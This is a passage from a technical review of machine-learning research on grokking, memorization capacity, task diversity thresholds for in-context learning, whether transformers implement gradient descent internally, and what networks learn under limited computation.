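Near the critical size, both circuits might also contribute to the trained network's answers, giving middling accuracy on unseen sums. To look for this outcome, called *semi-grokking*, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 sums. At least six clearly showed it at the end of training, including one that reached 83 percent accuracy. The theory allowed for semi-grokking but did not require it, so this result supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does.

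The critical size also varies between networks. A semi-grokking network reached about 70 percent accuracy with around 2,000 sums, more than twice as many as the ungrokking networks needed for the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

### Critical sizes for text

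Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, looked for similar thresholds in text. They define the critical size differently, as the smallest number of examples with which a model reaches its converged test accuracy. For addition modulo 113, the critical size was about 2,000 sums. Their network memorized these within 500 steps and generalized after about 3,500. With much more data, it generalized after about 500 steps, almost as soon as it fitted the training set.

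They then trained one-layer transformers to tell positive from negative film reviews. To delay generalization, they made the starting weights ten times larger than usual and used weak weight decay. Accuracy on new reviews stayed near chance for about 350,000 steps and then jumped to about 87 percent. With less data, accuracy fell gradually to about 67 percent instead of collapsing. On Yelp reviews, cutting the data by 90 percent lowered accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. Larger models needed more film reviews to reach the same accuracy.

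These are tiny classifiers, and the researchers adjusted the starting weights to make them grok, so the results are of little use for estimating the size of any threshold in a modern language model. The gradual transition is more informative. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation relies on the absence of circuits between the memorizing and general ones. A model that judges reviews can use many partial rules, such as counting words of praise, and can gain or lose them one at a time.

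### How much a model can memorize

A network can also stop memorizing because it runs out of room. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this capacity by training transformers of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. The number of bits memorized is the length of the data without the model minus its length when compressed using the model's predictions. As the amount of data grew, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

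Each random sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 sequences. The measured capacity is a lower limit, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. Models memorized small datasets. As a dataset approached the model's capacity, performance on new text got worse, and once it exceeded capacity, performance improved quickly, a pattern called *double descent*. One explanation they offer is that a model without room for each example has to save space by sharing information between examples. They call the change "grokking", but it appears as the dataset grows, not as training continues. The measurement also doesn't distinguish general rules from heuristics, since both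 can save space.

Large language models are far past this point. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the data. It could still memorize some passages, especially ones that occur many times.

Limited capacity cannot explain grokking in modular addition, where the networks had capacity to spare. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) studied the role of capacity directly by training small transformers on half of each table for division modulo a prime. These networks stored only about 0.785 bits per parameter, so capacity depends heavily on the task and the training setup. At that rate, memorizing the training half of the table for the prime 113 takes about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks to master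 the task were slightly smaller, so they probably could not store the full table and had found a more compact solution.

Somewhat larger networks had room for the table but still generalized immediately. Only networks that were larger still memorized first and generalized later. Song and Ye explain this as a race. They timed memorization separately, using random answers, and found that it took about

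12.07 · e^(11.1f) epochs

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Filling half the capacity takes about 3,100 epochs, and filling a tenth takes about 37. Larger networks also learn the rule faster, but their memorization time falls more steeply, so beyond a certain size memorization wins the race. The size at which the two times cross was correlated with the size at which grokking began, though with a consistent offset. The fitted curves also predicted that for primes above about 168, where the training sets are larger, no network size would consistently show a delay. Tests at 197 and 199 agreed.

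### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues' theory depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues used none in the run that took about a million steps. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks without regularization did not grok. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent has some built-in tendency that acts like weak weight decay.

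One candidate is a preference for large margins. The margin is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, with the total size of the weights held fixed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* cites a proof that the trigonometric solution maximizes the margin, and other work linking margin maximization to grokking in similar networks. This idea is close to that of efficiency, but it doesn't require an explicit penalty on the weights.

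*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) identifies another obstacle. Without weight decay, networks near the boundary sometimes begin to grok and then abruptly stop, because their scores have become so large that rounding errors reduce the corrections from many training examples to exactly zero. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the scores within a range the computer can handle. This would explain some failures to grok without weight decay, but not why a network that can keep training would end up with the rule rather than memorized answers.

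Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) argue in *When Data Falls Short* that their experiments refute explanations based on weight decay. They trained a "teacher" network on addition or subtraction modulo 113, then trained a "student" on the same operation modulo 107 using both the teacher's output probabilities and the right answers. The student generalized without weight decay, and its norm rose as it generalized. But without weight decay or a teacher, their networks failed to generalize within 15,000 iterations, so the student's success may be due to the teacher. A rising norm is also compatible with the efficiency theory, which concerns the scores a circuit produces for a given norm.

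Two studies support a role for the norm. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 20 training runs, 14 of which had a clear delay. In all 14, the norm was lower when the network generalized than when it had finished memorizing. Runs in which the norm fell faster generalized sooner, but the norm at the time of memorization did not predict when a run would generalize. These findings are only correlational. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that the norm causes the delay, based on experiments that rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value at generalization. Together with ungrokking, this makes efficiency a good explanation of what happens when weight decay is present. It is still unclear what takes the place of weight decay when it is absent.

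### Extra training above and below the critical size

The addition experiments modulo 113 show that extra training can have opposite effects depending on the amount of data.

| Training sums | Share of all sums | Training | Accuracy on unseen sums | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 390 | From 3% | Continued from a perfect network | Near zero for the smallest sets | Varma and colleagues |
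| 800 to 1,000 | 6 to 8% | Continued from a perfect network | About 70% in some runs | Varma and colleagues |
| 1,532 | 12% | 18 million epochs from random weights | 100%, after a long plateau at 55% | Varma and colleagues |
| 2,554 | 20% | 40,000 epochs from random weights | No generalization | Nanda and colleagues |
| 3,830 | 30% | About 10,000 epochs from random weights | Near 100% | Nanda and colleagues |
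| 7,661 or more | 60% or more | From random weights | Near 100% with no delay | Nanda and colleagues |

The network trained on 1,532 sums generalized, while the one trained on 2,554 did not. The larger set was also large enough to learn the rule from, but 40,000 epochs were probably too few. A threshold measured within a fixed training budget can therefore be well above the critical size as Varma and colleagues define it. This may also be why Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed, even though its strength should not affect the critical size under the efficiency theory. Their networks had 100,000 steps, and stronger decay usually speeds up grokking.

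Above the critical size, computation can substitute for data, but much more of it is needed. The network with 1,532 sums had 40 percent as much data as Nanda and colleagues' main network and needed about 1,800 times as many epochs. Each epoch covered fewer sums, so this is roughly 700 times the computation. The figure comes from a single run that Varma and colleagues chose as an example, and most runs of this kind would give a different figure.

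Below the critical size, more training with weight decay favors memorization and can even erase a rule the network has already learned. To keep the rule, the network would need more examples or information about the rule from elsewhere. Singh and colleagues used a teacher to provide such information, and their students generalized from 20 percent of the table, where training without a teacher had failed for 30,000 iterations. But 20 percent of the sums modulo 107 is about 2,290 examples, well above the 1,532 that were enough for modulus 113. The teacher may therefore have saved the students a very long training run rather than made up for a true shortage of data.

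## In-context learning experiments: many tasks or few, short training or long

Each of the arithmetic networks learned a single operation. A language model can also pick up a task from examples in its input, such as a few English words paired with their French translations, and then do the task on a new word without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. A network could do this by storing the tasks from its training and recognizing which one the examples come from, or by learning a procedure that also works for tasks that weren't in its training. Experimenters can limit the number of tasks while supplying unlimited examples of each, and so study a shortage of task diversity separately from a shortage of examples.

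### Regression with a limited set of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An input x is also eight numbers, and its answer is y = w·x + noise, where w·x means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A sequence contains up to 16 pairs of x and y, all with the same w, and the network has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. The researchers drew K tasks at random before training and built every training sequence from those K. The inputs and noise were new each time, so no sequence repeated.

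They compared the network with two ideal predictors. The *memorizing predictor* is the best possible one for the training tasks. It has a list of all K of them and gives each a weight that depends on how well it fits the pairs so far:

weight of task i ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors of task i) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. It then predicts with the weighted average of the K tasks. The *general predictor* is the best possible one when w could be any list of numbers drawn from the same bell curve as the training tasks. It is a standard method called ridge regression, which estimates w as

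(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y holds their answers, and I is the identity matrix. This is an ordinary least-squares fit with a slight pull towards zero.

A version with one number instead of eight shows how the two predictors differ. Suppose the only training tasks are slopes of 1 and −1, and a new task has a slope of 0.5. After the pairs (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), the memorizing predictor puts nearly all its weight on slope 1 and predicts 3 for x = 3. The general predictor estimates a slope of 0.476 and predicts 1.43, close to the correct 1.5. On a training task, the memorizing predictor does better. If the slope is 1, its estimate after a single pair (1, 1) is 0.999, while the general predictor's is only 0.8. The general predictor therefore has a higher training loss, which makes it surprising that training ever produces it.

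### Where the network switches

The main network had eight layers and was trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 tasks, it performed like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its performance moved gradually towards that of the general predictor, and with 32,768 tasks it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks. Even with that many tasks, the memorizing predictor is still much worse than ridge regression on new ones, so the network was not just storing so many tasks that every new one resembled an old one. The network also outperformed a blurred version of the memorizing predictor, in which each stored task stands for a range of similar tasks.

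To find a sharper threshold, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of training sequences per task. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, this moved the network towards the memorizing predictor and away from the general one. With 32,768 or more, it moved the network closer to the general predictor, even though the additional sequences came from the same set of tasks. Larger batches and longer training gave the same threshold. More data can therefore make in-context learning worse if the data contain too few tasks.

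A smaller, four-layer network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which stayed the same when the researchers trained the network for four times as long. Below the threshold, this network approached the general predictor and then moved away from it. The time of closest approach grew roughly as K^0.47, where K is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks about doubled that time.

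The threshold grew slowly as the tasks became more complex. It was roughly 16,000 tasks for lists of 8 numbers, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover every possibility grows exponentially with list length. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Making the small network wider or deeper raised the threshold, which suggests that a shortage of parameters favors the general solution. Widening the large network did not change its threshold.

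### A race between recall and copying

One explanation for the threshold is that the network cannot store any more tasks. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) tested this on a simpler problem. The researchers generated K items, each a random list of 63 numbers with one of two labels. Each sequence contained 100 labeled items, followed by one of them repeated without its label. The network could either recall the missing label from its weights or copy it from the sequence. Their one-layer transformer learned to recall when K was below about 10,000 and to copy when K was above it. Near that number, some networks learned to recall and others to copy, depending on their random starting weights, and few learned a mixture.

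Nguyen and Reddy modeled the network as two parts whose outputs add together. The attention layer copies labels, and the feedforward layers, which process one position at a time, recall them. Early in training, copying develops according to

dw/dt = (c/100) · (eˢ − c₂w)

ds/dt = (c/100) · w · eˢ

where w is the strength of the copied label's effect on the output, s is how sharply attention picks out the matching item, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1. The important quantity is c, the average probability that recall alone gives to the wrong label. It is 0.5 while recall is guessing. Once recall gives the right label a probability of 99 percent, c is 0.01, and copying develops about 50 times more slowly. When there are few items, the network memorizes them before it has learned to copy, and then has almost nothing left to gain from copying. When there are many, memorizing takes longer and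 copying develops first.

On this account, the threshold depends on relative learning speeds, as in the race that Song and Ye described for grokking, and a network may switch to copying while it still has room to memorize. Capacity can also matter, because if the feedforward layers cannot store all the labels, c never reaches zero, and the equations imply that the network will eventually learn to copy, however slowly. Nguyen and Reddy say that whether speed or capacity sets the limit depends on the architecture.

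### Longer training can undo in-context learning

Aaditya Singh, Stephanie Chan and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning can fade if training continues long enough. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced this by regularizing the attention weights more heavily than the feedforward weights. Their network first learned to copy labels from the context, but it kept slowly memorizing them. As it came to rely on memorized labels, regularization gradually eroded the copying mechanism, and accuracy on new items fell to chance.

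This is the reverse of grokking, probably because the training loss differs. In modular addition, memorized answers and the general rule fit the training sums equally well. In the regression experiment, the memorizing predictor is more accurate on the training tasks, so further training can lower the loss by moving the network toward it.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, developed this idea into a formula. They describe training as weighing evidence for a memorizing predictor M against evidence for a general predictor G. They assume that networks start with a preference for simple solutions, and that evidence builds up more slowly than the number of training steps, N. The log-odds in favor of M are then

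log-odds = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC, with ΔC = log 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β)

ΔL is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's. C_M and C_G are the description lengths of M and G in bits. The researchers estimated each one by compressing a program for the predictor together with any data it needs. C_M grows with the number of tasks, because M has to store them all. If p is the probability corresponding to the log-odds, the network's prediction should be p times M's prediction plus (1 − p) times G's.

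Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the simpler predictor wins. Later the loss term overtakes it. The two terms are equal at step

N* = (ΔC / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔC = 10, the network switches to the memorizing predictor M at step 10,000. At step 2,500, M's weight is still below 1 percent. Adding tasks until ΔC reaches 20 delays the switch to step 40,000. If the extra tasks also halve M's advantage in loss, because a longer list makes its predictions more like G's, the switch comes at step 160,000. As that advantage approaches zero, the switching step N* goes to infinity.

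### Few urns or many, short training or long

In one setting that Wurgaft and colleagues studied, a network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. Each urn has its own fixed proportions of eight types of ball. The memorizing predictor infers which of the training urns the balls probably came from. The general predictor adds one to the count of each type and converts the counts to proportions, so after 12 draws that include 5 red balls, it gives red a probability of (5 + 1)/(12 + 8), or 30 percent.

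The researchers trained networks for 100,000 steps on between 4 and 4,096 urns. Networks trained on few urns memorized them straight away and still behaved like the memorizing predictor at the end of training. Networks trained on an intermediate number, such as 256, first approached the general predictor, then drifted towards the memorizing one and got worse on new urns. Networks trained on the most urns usually still behaved like the general predictor at the end.

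With up to 128 urns, 100,000 training steps were enough to measure when the switch happened. With 256 and 512 urns, the researchers trained for up to 2 million and 10 million steps, respectively, and gradually reduced the size of the weight updates. The time to the switch grew faster than the number of urns, as the formula predicts, but the models in these two largest cases moved towards memorizing more slowly than predicted.

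For an intermediate number of tasks, cutting training short favors the general solution, whereas in modular addition it favored memorizing. Using a small network has a similar effect here, since networks with wider feedforward layers memorized more. The formula represents this effect of width as a weaker penalty on complexity.

The formula has only three fitted parameters (α, β and γ) for each set of 11 training runs. It explained an average of 97 percent of the variance in the regression networks' predictions and did about as well on combinations of diversity and training length that the researchers left out of the fit. Its weakest part is the measure of complexity, because a program that compresses well may be hard for a transformer to implement. In three versions of a classification task, the researchers had to multiply the size of the general predictor's code by five to get a good fit.

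### Does memorizing stop above the threshold?

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the general predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, networks moved closer to the general predictor throughout training, but they approached the memorizing predictor even faster, so by relative distance they were becoming more like memorizers the whole time. Wurgaft and colleagues suspect that with enough training, any of these networks would eventually move away from the general predictor.

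The measurements do not conflict, since a network can approach both predictors at once. The conclusion about very long training is harder to support. Those networks saw about 13 million sequences each, while the networks in the longest runs by Raventós and colleagues saw about a billion and, above the threshold, still did not turn away from the general predictor. The runs by Raventós and colleagues also used thousands of tasks instead of hundreds, and noisier answers, which make similar tasks harder to tell apart.

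*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, April 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The networks could either identify which training chain a sequence came from and recall its probabilities, or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. The study found two thresholds.

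| Number of training chains | Early solution | Solution after long training | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorizing | Memorizing | Memorizing develops first |
| About 94 to 7,000 | General | Memorizing | The general solution develops first, but memorizing reaches a lower loss |
| More than about 7,000 | General | General | The network cannot store and retrieve the chains |

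The evidence that learning speed sets the lower threshold is strong, because Gibson and colleagues changed the speeds directly. The threshold about doubled when they slowed learning of the general solution without altering the architecture, and it rose about tenfold when they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of the chain that each sequence came from.

The upper threshold is an extrapolation. As the number of chains increased, the general solution lasted longer before memorizing replaced it, and the curve fitted to these times goes to infinity at about 7,000 chains. Near that point, halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the time. A separate extrapolation, from the fraction of chains that networks had memorized, gave about 5,000. To test whether capacity caused the threshold, the researchers built a simplified model of the memorizing mechanism. Removing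 one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions cut the model's threshold by a factor of ten.

If regression works the same way, Wurgaft and colleagues would be right about networks that have room for all their tasks, and Raventós and colleagues would be right about networks that don't. The small regression network's lower threshold fits this account. It is less clear why widening the larger network left its threshold unchanged.

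### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

A network that uses the general predictor learns each new task from examples, so it contains its own learning algorithm. If that algorithm works by optimization, the network might count as a mesa-optimizer. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) argued that the algorithm can work this way, and showed that a single attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent.

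Suppose the input contains n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a linear model W should minimize the squared error

L(W) = (1/2n) · Σ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

Starting from W = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size r gives W = (r/n) · Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ. The model's prediction for a new input x is then

(r/n) · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

An attention layer can compute the same sum. It compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each other position, and adds up the *values* at those positions, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. If the query is x, the keys are the xᵢ and the values are the yᵢ, the result is the gradient-descent prediction, up to the constant r/n. For the earlier pairs (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) and the new input 3, the sum is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 6 = 7.5, and with r/n = 0.2 the prediction is 1.5, which is correct. But the step size is part of the layer's weights, so it has to be the same for every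 task. One step also usually gives only a rough answer.

The construction uses *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax that normally turns the matches into proportions. It shows what a layer could do. To check what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten inputs and ten noise-free examples, drawing new tasks at every step. The layer's predictions almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent with the best fixed step size, and they got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. After a correction for scale, the trained weights also matched those in the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged.

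Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with as many steps as the network had layers. They matched a variant that also adjusts the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the loss, after the researchers tuned the variant's settings. Five layers required tuning ten numbers, so that match is less impressive than the one for a single layer. Networks with standard softmax attention also resembled gradient descent, but less closely.

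These networks trained directly on regression problems, while language models train on predicting the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came closer to language modeling by training networks to predict the next state of simulated systems that change over time according to a hidden rule. To do this by gradient descent, a network would first have to combine each state with the one before it, because the earlier state is the input and the later one is the answer. Consistent with this, the researchers could read the preceding state almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer. They conclude that next-token training produced a gradient-based optimizer spread across several layers, which they call a mesa-optimizer.

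### Objections from real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that these findings have little bearing on language models, whose training text is not made up of paired examples. They also compared the 2022 construction with the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. At that model's size, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, whereas LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This mismatch is weaker evidence than it appears, because many different matrices produce the same computation, as von Oswald and colleagues had noted.

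Changing the order of the examples is a better test. Plain gradient descent on the whole set of examples averages their errors, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labeled news items in ten different orders, and its predictions changed with the order. Plain gradient descent therefore cannot completely describe in-context learning in that model, though the model could still use another learning algorithm that depends on order.

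Even for linear regression, later work disagrees about which algorithm transformers learn. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) analyzes a version of gradient descent that rescales its steps to suit the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead use a second-order method, which accounts for the curvature of the loss and needs far fewer steps. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) derives a condition on the training data under which a one-layer linear transformer, trained to predict the next item in a sequence, learns to implement gradient descent. When the condition fails, the network generally does not implement plain gradient descent. For classification, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers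 may use kernel gradient descent.

### Is the general solution a mesa-optimizer?

We cannot answer this from the regression thresholds, because Raventós and colleagues compared only the networks' predictions with those of ridge regression. A network can get the ridge answer by improving an estimate step by step or by computing the formula directly. The definition from Hubinger and colleagues requires a search guided by an internal objective. A single attention layer that computes one weighted sum hardly fits this definition, because it compares no alternatives and the squared error appears only in the researchers' description of it. A deep network that reduces the error over several layers is a better candidate, although it too refines a single solution without comparing it with others.

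The memorizing predictor is arguably more like search, since it scores K stored tasks against the examples. So a shortage of tasks does not clearly make a network less search-like, although it does limit the network to the tasks it was trained on.

In the Markov-chain experiment, Gibson and colleagues traced the general solution to an *induction head*, a mechanism that training on repeated text can damage in language models. One attention layer marks each state with the state before it. The next layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. This mechanism generalizes to new chains without doing anything that resembles optimization. Greater task diversity therefore favors a general learning procedure, but the problem and the architecture determine whether that procedure optimizes anything.

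Even where gradient descent describes a network's in-context learning well, the objective is only to predict the examples in the current input, and the fitted model disappears when the input ends. This is very different from the objectives people worry about in mesa-optimizers, which could guide a system's behavior in new situations. The main 2022 experiments also drew new tasks at every training step, so they do not show how many tasks a network needs before it learns to perform gradient descent internally.

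## Experiments that limit how much a model can compute

A transformer that runs an iterative algorithm such as gradient descent within its layers can take only as many steps as those layers allow. Researchers study what networks learn when they have too few steps by using tasks whose exact solution is short to write down but takes many steps to run.

### Simulating an automaton or learning its patterns

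An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A fixed rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. Under rule 54, a cell flips if at least one neighbor is 1 and otherwise stays the same, so the row 00100 becomes 01110 and then 10001. In longer rows, small patterns called gliders travel and collide in regular ways.

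Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 64 steps of the cellular automaton rule 54. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others learned to write out intermediate rows first. The compute budget covered training the network and running it on a test set, including the compute used to write intermediate rows. For each budget, the researchers looked for the network that gave the shortest total description of the data.

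At small compute budgets, the direct networks did better, and the amount of structure they extracted (their epiplexity) at first rose with compute. Past a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows abruptly began to do better, and both total description length and epiplexity dropped. Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks had been learning more and more about gliders and their collisions, while the others had found the short brute-force solution of applying the rule repeatedly.

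They inferred this from description lengths, without examining the networks' internal computations. The switch was also between two kinds of network they had trained separately. The step-by-step networks wrote out intermediate rows because their training data contained those rows, so the experiment does not show a network learning on its own to work in stages.

Of the versions that wrote out intermediate rows in 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages, only the one with 16 beat direct prediction. In that version each stage covers four steps, so a cell's new value depends on at most nine cells of the previous written row, which have 512 possible combinations. With eight stages, it can depend on 17 cells, which have 131,072 possible combinations. Finzi and colleagues suggest that with fewer stages, the disadvantage of writing extra rows outweighed the small simplification of each prediction.

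### Shortcuts through a step-by-step process

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied networks with fewer layers than the task has steps. Their simplest task was to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even. The step-by-step method keeps a running answer and flips it at every 1, which takes 100 steps for 100 bits. A transformer can instead count the ones in a single attention layer and then look up whether the count is odd.

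A more general shortcut works for any process with a fixed set of states. Each input symbol corresponds to a table that gives the next state for every current state. Two neighboring tables can be merged into one that covers both steps, and repeating this pairwise merging covers 100 steps in seven rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate every such process with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. For many processes, a fixed number of layers is enough for any length.

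They then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such processes, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every process, the best of 20 runs reached over 99 percent accuracy on new sequences. The networks saw at most a million sequences, far too few to reach that accuracy by memorizing.

The learned shortcuts were fragile, though. On the odd-or-even task, accuracy fell when the share of ones moved away from one half and when the sequences became longer. The shortcut is in principle a general rule, but the networks probably relied partly on memorizing which counts are odd, and only for counts that were common in training. Counts far above 50 were not, because they almost never occur in 100 random bits. Recurrent networks, which apply the same update to each symbol in turn, kept perfect accuracy. So did transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write out each state, with a built-in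 preference for recent symbols.

A shortage of data increased the difference between the architectures. In another test, the networks had to track the order of five objects, and Liu and colleagues hid some of the intermediate states from them during training. When few states were revealed, the transformers could fail to find a good solution, but the recurrent networks still learned the task.

### Arithmetic by many heuristics

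Language models also have a fixed number of layers for each token. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". About 200 neurons (individual units) in each middle and late layer accounted for most of the accuracy, and 91 percent of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One became active when the answer lay between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because many of these neurons each raise its score a little.

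To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy started at about 95 percent. It fell by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. The heuristics gave the right answer slightly less total support on prompts that the model got wrong than on prompts it got right. The mistakes did not come from a lack of applicable heuristics.

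In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public training snapshots, heuristics were the main mechanism at every stage from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. In grokking on modular addition, by contrast, a general rule replaced memorized answers.

Nikankin and colleagues did not vary the number of layers, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether this limit causes the heuristics. A lack of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because the modular addition network found a general rule with very few layers. The way the models tokenize numbers may matter too. Llama 3 8B uses a single token for each number up to 1,000, which makes the schoolbook method of working digit by digit hard to apply. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model with single-digit tokens might work differently.

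### Using the same layers again

A *looped transformer* passes its input through the same block of layers several times, which gives it more steps of computation without more parameters. Researchers can therefore study the effects of having too few steps and too few parameters separately.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave networks a shuffled list of links that joined 16 points in a cycle. The network had to name the point reached after following a given number of links from a starting point. A looped network, which applied the same four layers eight times, learned the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer network, which does the same computation per input with eight times as many parameters, failed in all five. It succeeded in four of five runs at a lower learning rate, so looping made the task easier to learn but was not essential.

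The two kinds of network solved the task differently. Sesodia and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the points along the path using the network's internal state. In the looped network, the classifiers could identify the points one after another over successive loops. In the ordinary network, on a path of four links, they could identify none of the later points in the first 25 layers, then all of them within the next five.

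The looped networks also adapted to the number of loops available. On a path of eight links, most networks with 16 loops followed about one link per loop, while those with four loops followed several per loop. To test whether the networks used the intermediate points on the path, the researchers took part of the internal state from a run with a different starting point and copied it into the current run. If they did this late enough, the network finished the other run's path.

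In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where the facts are stored in the model's weights. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model must first recall John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. An ordinary transformer recalls the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later ones. If it has stored the second fact only in the early layers, the later layers cannot recall it. A looped transformer can recall both facts with the same layers on different passes.

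Kohli and colleagues trained networks on 40,000 invented facts, 5 percent of which never appeared in a two-fact question. Ordinary networks could not combine those facts however long they trained, even when they used as much computation per input as looped networks. The looped networks first memorized the training answers, then learned to answer new questions about facts they had already seen in combination. They needed much more training before they could combine the facts they had seen only in isolation.

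Running extra loops after training let the networks follow longer chains of facts than they had trained on, but too many loops made the answers worse. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a survey of looped transformers, reports strong generalization to longer algorithmic problems when the number of loops increases with problem length.

Looping may also affect what larger models memorize. Kohli and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Saunshi and colleagues trained looped language models on 250 billion tokens of text. Compared with ordinary models of the same depth, the looped models had a stronger bias towards reasoning but were worse at memorizing and at predicting text. They have fewer parameters in which to store facts, so the result resembles the effect of using a smaller network. It is less clear whether looped models work through one reasoning step per loop. Sesodia and colleagues discuss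 a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues that found little evidence of this in Huginn-3.5B, a looped language model. Differences in training and in the methods for reading the model's internal state may partly explain that finding.

### Predicting with hidden inputs

Simulating an automaton and following links each involve a single sequence of steps, so neither is search. Finzi and colleagues came closer to search with a task that hides part of the input. They used rule 30, another cellular automaton, which researchers believe is hard to run backwards. Each example began with a row of 32 random cells. The network saw all but the first h of them, with h between 0 and 5, and had to predict the row four steps later.

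This data is easy to generate, since a program only has to run the rule and delete h cells, but it is harder to predict. With three hidden cells, there are eight possible starting rows. An ideal predictor could run the rule on all eight, predict the output one cell at a time, and discard each candidate that turns out to be wrong. If three of the output cells each rule out half of the remaining candidates, the predictor's loss is one bit on each of those cells and zero on the others, for a total of three bits.

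The trained networks reached this ideal loss of h bits, but the training compute they needed grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues note that this growth fits a strategy of trying all 2^h candidates. Epiplexity also rose with h, so the networks had learned more than the simple program that generated the data. The researchers compare this to a murder mystery, where the author can choose the murderer first but the reader has to work out who it was.

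This is the best evidence for search in these experiments, but it is indirect. All the networks had three layers of the same width, so they did about the same amount of computation per input whether there was one candidate or 32. The exponential growth was in training. To try 32 candidates, a network would have to test them in parallel within its three layers. Five hidden cells can affect at most 13 cells of the output, so a network might instead have learned special rules for that part of the row. Nobody has examined the networks to find out which they do.

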